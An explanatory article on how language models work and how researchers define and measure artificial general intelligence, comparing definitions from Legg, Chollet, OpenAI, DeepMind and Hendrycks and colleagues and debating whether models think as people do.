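# Artificial general intelligence and language models: how they differ, and how far off AGI is

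## What is a language model, and what does "general intelligence" add?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities, such as learning, reasoning, planning and remembering. The exact definition is disputed. Morris (2024) guessed in *Levels of AGI*, a summary of work at Google DeepMind, that 100 experts would give 100 related but different definitions. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now use them to write software, translate, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. No other system built so far comes as close to AGI, but people disagree sharply about how close language models are, and much of that disagreement concerns how the models work.

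### From text to probabilities

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted to numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. One common way to build the list is to start with single characters, find the two entries that most often appear next to each other in a large sample of text, merge them into a new entry, and repeat until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. The tokenizer of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, split the word "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer".

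The network takes in the tokens so far and gives every entry in the list a probability of coming next. Most current models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017, or close variants. A transformer's central operation is attention, which computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention lets the network connect "it" with "trophy". To produce text, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

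Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any sequence and requires no assumptions about language. The network estimates the factors on the right.

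Take "Tea is hot." as four tokens, counting the full stop, with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Tea | 0.001 |
| Tea | is | 0.2 |
| Tea is | hot | 0.1 |
| Tea is hot | . | 0.3 |

The product is 0.000006, or six in a million. If we replace "hot" with "loud", which has a probability of 0.0001, and keep the other numbers the same, the product falls to six in a billion. Both figures are tiny because any particular sentence is improbable, but the network gives the first sentence a probability a thousand times higher than the second.

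### How training proceeds

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The network processes an enormous body of text, predicting the next token at each position by assigning probabilities to the possible tokens. It receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. If the next token is "hot" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.2, it would be about 1.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to lower the penalty. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

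Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about the world into these weights. Whatever helps prediction can end up there, and quite a lot helps. To give a high probability to the right continuation of "17 × 24 =" the network needs either a memory of that sum or some way of multiplying, and to predict the culprit's name on the last page of a detective story it helps to have kept track of the plot. (Whether prediction of this sort amounts to thought is a separate dispute.)

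A model fresh from pre-training does little except continue text. If it is given a question, it may respond with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, as OpenAI did in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They usually also train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the language model towards responses that the second network scores highly.

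Reinforcement learning can also use tasks that a program can check. The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests, and writes many attempts, including the intermediate steps. A program checks the results, and training makes the token sequences that led to correct results more probable and the others less probable. No person has to write out the steps. Models trained to write such steps before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 (2024) brought the approach to wide notice, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with public weights, in January 2025. The method depends on automatic checking, which is easy for mathematics and code but usually hard for a business plan or legal advice.

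"It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of pre-training but a poor one of the finished system. The finished system still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but reinforcement learning changes what those probabilities mean. During pre-training, a probability of 0.1 for "hot" is a forecast, judged by how often people write "hot" in that position. After reinforcement learning, the same number is closer to a habit of writing "hot" that often, formed because answers of that kind earned reward. A perfect imitator of human text would repeat common arithmetic mistakes about as often as people make them, whereas rewarding correct answers trains the model against those mistakes. How much ability this adds has to be determined by testing.

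### Weights, context window and harness

A model in use draws on information in its weights and its context window. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, so a conversation doesn't change them. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation, any documents, and what it has written so far. The smallest GPT-2 had room for about a thousand tokens, and current models have room for hundreds of thousands or more.

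Suppose an office manager explains her firm's filing rules to a model. The model can apply them at once because they are in its context window. When she opens a new conversation the next morning, it starts from the same weights, and the model no longer has the rules unless she or some software adds them to the context window again. Products that advertise a memory typically save notes and load the relevant ones into the context window later. One of the main disputes about AGI is how far such notes can substitute for lasting learning.

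The software that loads those notes is part of the harness, which is everything around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A harness lets a model take actions as well as answer questions. Say a user reports a fault in a program. The harness puts the report into the context window along with a list of available commands. The model writes a command, perhaps to open a file, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the budget runs out. A model that acts, sees the result and acts again in this way is an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found that usage of the term varies. OpenAI's definition stresses independence (agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), whereas Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stresses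 that the model directs its own process and its use of tools.

The harness, meaning the software around a model, complicates any claim about how intelligent the model is. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often don't disclose its inner workings, its parts may be hard to separate, and testing the model alone would reveal little about how the product performs. They acknowledge a drawback: the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system still seems right for judging what it can do. But two scores for the same weights can differ because of the harness alone, so a comparison between models needs to use the same harness or at least report which ones were used.

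### Where the term "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud worried, among other things, about a war machine that could run and resupply itself without people. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The definition did not require the systems to be conscious or to resemble the brain.

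The term spread from a separate coinage. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, and that he thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". None of them knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007. "Strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel disliked the implication that existing systems were weak, which seemed needlessly rude when IBM's Deep Blue was a very strong chess player. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about machines having minds.

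Deep Blue was also the kind of program that the term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to contrast with. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers who felt, around 2000, that their field had narrowed to mastering single tasks and lost sight of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. She points out that much of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped the field advance.

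A narrow system can be highly skilled. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which performs at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, but only at one thing. Breadth and skill are separate scales, and language models are hard to place on them because their skill varies so much between tasks. A single model can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a tax form, which makes it much broader than Deep Blue. Morris placed the models of 2023 at "Emerging" on the general scale, roughly the level of an unskilled person, but noted that they matched competent or even expert adults on some narrow tasks.

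"General intelligence" means more than covering a long list of subjects. It requires human-level skill across the whole range, without large gaps. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from Goertzel's book also requires a system to be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built.

Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing, artificial or natural, because different abilities conflict: young children learn fast and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning, and that weakness may be a consequence of how they learn. Goertzel himself concedes that no real intelligence is totally general. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine might have more or less of. It is a much weaker objection to defining AGI by the range of human abilities,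 since people aren't totally general either, and a machine would only have to match what they can do.

### Ability, usefulness and physical action

Someone who asks whether AGI has arrived may want to know whether a system has general ability, can be used for real work, or can act in the physical world. Gubrud, who was thinking about factories and aeroplanes, combined all three in his definition. Later writers have separated them, and arguments about AGI often go wrong when one side is talking about ability and the other about usefulness or robots.

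A system can be useful without being generally capable, and the reverse. Speech recognition and recommendation software made money for years with almost no generality. A system could also do well on every cognitive test and still be too slow for a given job. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a fault in a minute is worth far more than one that takes six hours, and that a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time as well as correctly. They want systems tested on the actual workflow as well as on cognitive tests. Morris's framework defines AGI by what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed. It rates autonomy separately, from a tool under full human control to an agent that works alone, because people may choose not to leave a capable system unsupervised.

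Most definitions of AGI dropped physical action over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Mitchell, after robots kept failing at things like folding laundry, researchers came to treat AGI as mastery of cognitive tasks, and later as whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. These narrower definitions bring AGI closer even if robots don't improve. But some cognitive tasks may require a body, as The Decoder noted in its report on the framework that Morris summarised.

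## What would count as AGI?

Definitions of AGI differ in more than whether they require physical action. Some are based on what a system can already do, and others on how efficiently it learns. Among those that compare machines with people, some use an ordinary adult as the standard and others use Einstein. A model could therefore meet one definition and fail another, so a claim that AGI has arrived or is far off means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

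### Definitions without a human yardstick

Shane Legg, who proposed the term "AGI" to Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, wrote the best-known mathematical definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2007. Buteau, in *Lessons from Shane Legg*, quotes the version in words: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

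The agent $\pi$ is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ is a program, such as noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market, that returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$, a measure of its complexity. The sum runs over every environment in $E$, and the result, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

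The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in the environment's shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Earning half the available reward in the first therefore adds about 500 times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in the second. The weighting also keeps the sum over infinitely many environments finite.

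Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. The bigger problem for anyone asking about AGI is that the formula ranks agents on a scale without marking the point at which a machine matches a person. It also gives almost no weight to an office or a kitchen on its own, because describing either would take an enormously long program. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Legg himself defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do, possibly more.

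The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating performance on tests as intelligence. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the argument, a benchmark measures skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data without adding any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula has many terms, but its core is roughly a ratio, averaged over many tasks:

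$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two chess players reach the same strength, one after fifty games and the other after five million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Because the measure divides by experience, a language model trained on much of the public internet starts with a very large denominator. AGI in this sense would be a system that picks up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does, and Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for it.

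However, a system that learns inefficiently might still, with a vast amount of practice, do everything a person can do. It would be odd to deny that it was AGI merely because it needed so much practice. Chollet's measure is most useful for predicting how a system will handle something its training did not cover.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what governments and employers care about, and someone could in principle check it against labour statistics, but the result would depend on choices that the Charter leaves open. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The value of work also changes when machines can do it. If software makes translation nearly free, translation becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and meeting the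 definition depends more on work that software still can't do.

The Charter also requires autonomy, whereas the DeepMind framework that Morris summarised rates autonomy separately. A system could have the necessary ability without displacing many workers. In ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg is reported as saying that foundation models might reach AGI soon, but that practical deployment was still "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature.

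A cruder economic test is profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered counting a system as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. The paper rejects the idea because the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. That objection seems decisive to me against profit as a definition of intelligence, but a profit threshold may make sense in a contract, where two companies need a number that accountants can verify.

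### Ordinary adults, skilled adults and Einstein

DeepMind's framework, *Levels of AGI*, rates AI systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. Above the Emerging level, Competent means at least the 50th percentile, Expert the 90th, Virtuoso the 99th, and Superhuman better than everyone. A system gets one rating for its general ability across non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but its ratings on narrow tasks can be quite different. For example, Morris rated the large models of 2023 as Emerging overall, while Legg, as ITPro Today reports, placed those of 2024 at Expert, but only as narrow AI.

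"Competent AGI" probably comes closest to what most people mean by AGI. It is harder to reach than it sounds because systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at translation, a system has to match the median person who can translate, and one that beats half of all adults may be far below that level.

Legg now distinguishes two thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In his test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's details then spend months looking for a weak point, and the system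 passes if they find none.

Searching for weak points is a good idea because a developer can prepare for a known list of tasks more easily than for a determined opponent. But the search needs a rule about what counts as a weak point. People misjudge optical illusions and forget telephone numbers, and a determined team could find such failures in anyone within an afternoon. The fair rule is presumably to count only failures on tasks that most people manage.

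Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks for much more. He said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI must exhibit all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all" (quoted in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). His examples were a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and a new genre of art, and he added physical intelligence like that of elite athletes. In a speech that February, he again stressed "true creativity", meaning the ability to ask the right scientific question as well as answer it (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

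No individual person meets this standard. Einstein, for example, didn't found a genre of painting. Hassabis is describing what human brains have achieved collectively, which is a coherent goal but a strange threshold for "human-level". A system could replace nearly every office worker and still not meet it.

### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard between Legg's typical person and Hassabis's collection of geniuses. They count a system as AGI if its cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They explicitly do not require a superhuman aggregate of everyone's knowledge.

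Hendrycks and colleagues measure this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of data on how people's test scores vary together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, a statistical method called factor analysis groups those tests under a common ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of the broad abilities and give each 10% of the total score. Testers award points within each ability for narrower skills, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

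| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
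| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the draft a user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage within 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is the sum of its ten entries: 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. The 30-point gain over GPT-4 came mainly from reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6), and sound (6). Ten of those points came from images and sound, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Memory storage, memory retrieval, and speed didn't improve.

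GPT-5's scores also varied within individual abilities. It got 4 of the 6 points for retrieving ideas fluently but none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts presented as true). One sample hallucination question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. In reasoning, GPT-5 lost points only on induction, where it scored 2 of 4, and adaptation, where it scored 0 of 1. The adaptation test requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone.

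These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and much stronger models have come out since, so 57% does not describe the state of the field in late 2026. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, since the last points may be much harder to win than the first. The score depends on the weights too, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available outside memory storage. If storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, the same results would give a score of 44%.

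The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed dataset, so people can use the best tests available at the time and judge the results themselves. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically for the test, but it also means two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

### Can other strengths make up for a zero?

An average lets a strength in one ability offset a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence doesn't work like that: a mind that retains nothing can't compensate by being good at algebra. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, is much less forgiving. Here is GPT-5's, with each ability rescaled to a maximum of 100:

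$$\left(90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

The single zero, for long-term memory storage, makes the geometric mean 0 regardless of the other nine scores. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 for storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. The ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54.

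Both means belong to a family with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$s_i$ is the score for ability $i$. $M_p$ is the ordinary average when $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the lowest single score as $p$ falls further. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

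Fourati's published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 rather than 0 because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. The result depends heavily on that number, which doesn't reflect anything about GPT-5. With the ten entries above, using one billionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 8, one millionth gives about 15, and one hundredth gives 39. The published calculation also starts from an average of 58, one point more than the ten entries add up to.

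How we divide the abilities matters just as much. Older versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge the two and keep their combined weight of 20%, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 20 in the merged category, so it no longer has a zero, and the geometric mean comes to about 49. Fourati supports the score of 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning benchmark, but a rough match between percentages on unrelated scales is weak evidence.

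The objection therefore holds against the average, but it doesn't yield a better single number. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

### DeepMind's cognitive profile

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in March 2026 covers ten faculties and does not combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

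Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of the sample at reasoning and 20% at learning, and the profile would show both figures.

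A score below the human median on any faculty indicates a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. Their human comparison is a clear advance on the AGI Score, which uses a description of a "well-educated adult" instead of results from people who took the tests.

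The two approaches would probably score memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a large context window as a workaround that hides the lack of long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind deliberately ignore the mechanism and measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. A model whose harness saves and reloads good notes could therefore do well on DeepMind's memory tasks but score low on storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' stricter approach. I think DeepMind's approach is right for judging what a product can do, provided that the tests run long enough to show where the notes fail. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can look up the dates online.

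The profiles in DeepMind's paper are hypothetical, and the paper does not score any real system. Existing tests are weakest for five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five. Other researchers have since published results on some of the same faculties.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with three groups of people on 13 cognitive functions. The best model beat all three groups on nine of them, but models were markedly weaker in metacognition and self-awareness. Scores also varied far more among models than among the human groups, spanning about 45 points on an average function compared with about 9. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models with public weights text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the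 results with human data from the original studies. In one task, the test-taker has to notice when an item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. Models and people both wrongly accepted lures that resembled the right answer, but models also reported far more false matches on ordinary items. For most models, stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct less well than it did for people.

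DeepMind has also added a test of consistency. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a set of 544 simple, everyday prompts, released in November 2026, which checks whether a model answers correctly every time instead of just once. The March protocol treated variation between attempts mainly as a source of uncertainty about a system's score, whereas the newer test measures it directly. This makes sense because an adult who knows the answer to an easy question can usually give it every time.

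### Do human categories fit language models?

Both profiles sort machine abilities into categories that psychologists developed for people. Krakauer points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores. This is why a short test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't include.

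Language models show a similar pattern. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Much of this could simply reflect progress, since later models were better at everything than early ones. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived. This would fit growing specialisation, but the 64% figure is based on only four models.

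Hou and colleagues tested the categories more directly. They grouped tasks by the human ability each is supposed to measure, and these groups predicted models' performance no more reliably than random groups of the same size. If that result holds up, a working-memory score of 4 out of 10 may not describe any single ability in a model, and a good result on one working-memory task would be weak evidence that the model would do well on another.

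This makes a profile less useful for diagnosing what is wrong with a model, but I don't think it undermines the definition. A list of things people can do is still a reasonable list of things a human-level machine must do, even if the machine's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern from a person's. But testers will need to use more tasks to test each ability than they would for a person.

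### Moving goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost". The usual complaint is that critics raise the requirements whenever a machine meets them. Chess seemed to need real intelligence until Deep Blue won, and so did conversation until chatbots became fluent.

Some of this movement is legitimate. People took chess as a sign of intelligence because the humans who played it well could also do many other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without being able to do anything else. Chess was therefore a poor test, and dropping it did not change the requirement of general ability. The complaint is fair when someone changes the requirement itself, for instance by asking for an ordinary adult's abilities until a model comes close and then asking for Einstein's.

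The opposite charge is that companies lower the bar so they can announce success. At Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wished everyone could agree that AGI had "whooshed by". Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg made a milder objection in September 2026, calling it premature to declare AGI achieved, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI.

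DeepMind's leaders also have a commercial interest in denying that a rival reached AGI first, so the definitions deserve more attention than the motives. Nearly every current definition sets a lower bar than Gubrud's from 1997, which included running factories and military operations. "Minimal AGI" is deliberately a lower bar than Hassabis's standard. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has endorsed two different standards. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark, but he also writes that he shares Hassabis's definition, which includes coming up with new theories of physics. A model could meet the first definition and still be far from meeting the second.

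One workable approach is to fix the definition of AGI and the comparison group in advance, but change the tests as people find ways to pass them without the ability they are meant to measure.

### Which definitions require a body?

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Their tests still require a system to see, hear, speak and move a mouse pointer. One question is how a zip should move to close a suitcase, which a model can answer from a picture. *Levels of AGI* and Legg's definition of minimal AGI also cover only cognitive tasks.

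Hassabis explicitly includes physical skill in AGI. It's less clear whether Burnell and colleagues do, since they list control of a body or robot under generation but say their taxonomy concerns cognitive capabilities. OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention bodies, but much paid work, such as nursing and construction, requires a body.

| Definition | Test | Could a language model pass without a body? |
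|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Expected reward across all computable environments | It needs no body, but there is no pass mark |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Depends on how one counts physical work |
| The reported profit test | $100 billion in profit | Yes |
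| *Levels of AGI* | Percentile among skilled adults on non-physical tasks | Yes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical cognitive tasks, then months of searching for weak points | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Yes, if it can also handle images, sound and a pointer |
| Burnell and colleagues | Percentile among adults on each of ten faculties, with no official pass mark | Depends on whether testers include motor control |
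| Hassabis's standard | All human cognitive capabilities, plus physical intelligence | No |

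## Does a language model think and decide as a person does?

Most definitions of AGI that a language model could meet without a body ask what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Many people who deny that language models think are worried about the how. They suspect that a model reaches its answers by a route unlike thought, which will fail on questions nobody has tried yet. Researchers can now check some of this by looking inside the networks. (Thinking is a separate matter from consciousness, since a system could work its way from information to a conclusion without feeling anything.)

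### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning. They concluded that current language models already have general intelligence. They argue that we credit other people with understanding without looking inside their heads. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces, they write that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and they apply the same rule to machines. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and they judge what is sufficient by clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

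Chen and colleagues then drop every requirement that individual people would fail. A machine needn't be free of error or competent at everything, because no person is. It also doesn't need a human-like brain or superhuman ability. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached both. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Other researchers at the same university had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

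They answer most objections by pointing to a person with the same limitation. They compare the facts that models invent to people's false memories. In reply to the objection that models have no body, they cite Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They accept that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who took a single year. They liken models, which act only when prompted, to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked.

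This is consistent, but the standard changes. Daniel Story pointed out in a reply on Daily Nous that the comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later treats the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related shift in a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived. That version counts successes on many individual tasks but compares the machine with a "well-educated adult", and psychologists' tests of that standard require the whole profile of abilities. Counting successes misses gaps such as GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score. Chen and colleagues' conclusion follows if "sufficient" breadth can include such a gap, but more evidence of success on other tasks can't settle whether it should.

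The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. A program that looked up its replies in a table listing a good reply to every possible typed conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we already know that they have human brains. Similarly, we can identify fruit at a grocer's at a glance, but we would look harder if we knew that someone had been making convincing imitations.

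A real language model can't be such a table. With a list of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Kimi K3 has about $3 \times 10^{12}$ weights, so it must produce most of its answers by a method more compact than a table. Maudlin considers size irrelevant, and he is right about the meaning of "intelligence", because the table shows that a system can produce good output without being intelligent. Whether this is true of existing models depends on what their more compact method is.

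### What it takes to predict the next word

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whose team built the next-word predictor for Google's phone keyboard, argues that predicting the next word must include abilities such as arithmetic and guessing what people believe. In the introduction to a book on intelligence published by Antikythera, he lists sentences that such a program would have to finish. One is "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". Finishing it properly requires dividing the mountain's height (5,895 metres) by the thickness of an American penny (1.52 millimetres), which gives about 3.9 million. In another, Jen has stayed indoors for days after her dog's death, and the reader has to supply what her friends decided to do, which requires guessing what they believed Jen was feeling.

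Almost any exam can be rewritten as sentences to complete, so predicting the next word, which looks like a narrow task, includes every task a person can do at a keyboard. Researchers had long regarded text prediction as "AI complete", meaning that doing it properly would require solving general intelligence first, so they expected predictors to be mediocre. Agüera y Arcas expected the same until 2021, when Google's LaMDA, a large next-word predictor, held an interesting if imperfect conversation. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he now dates AGI to the first models that could handle language.

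Musser points out that language doesn't have this role in people. Brain damage can take away someone's speech and comprehension but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

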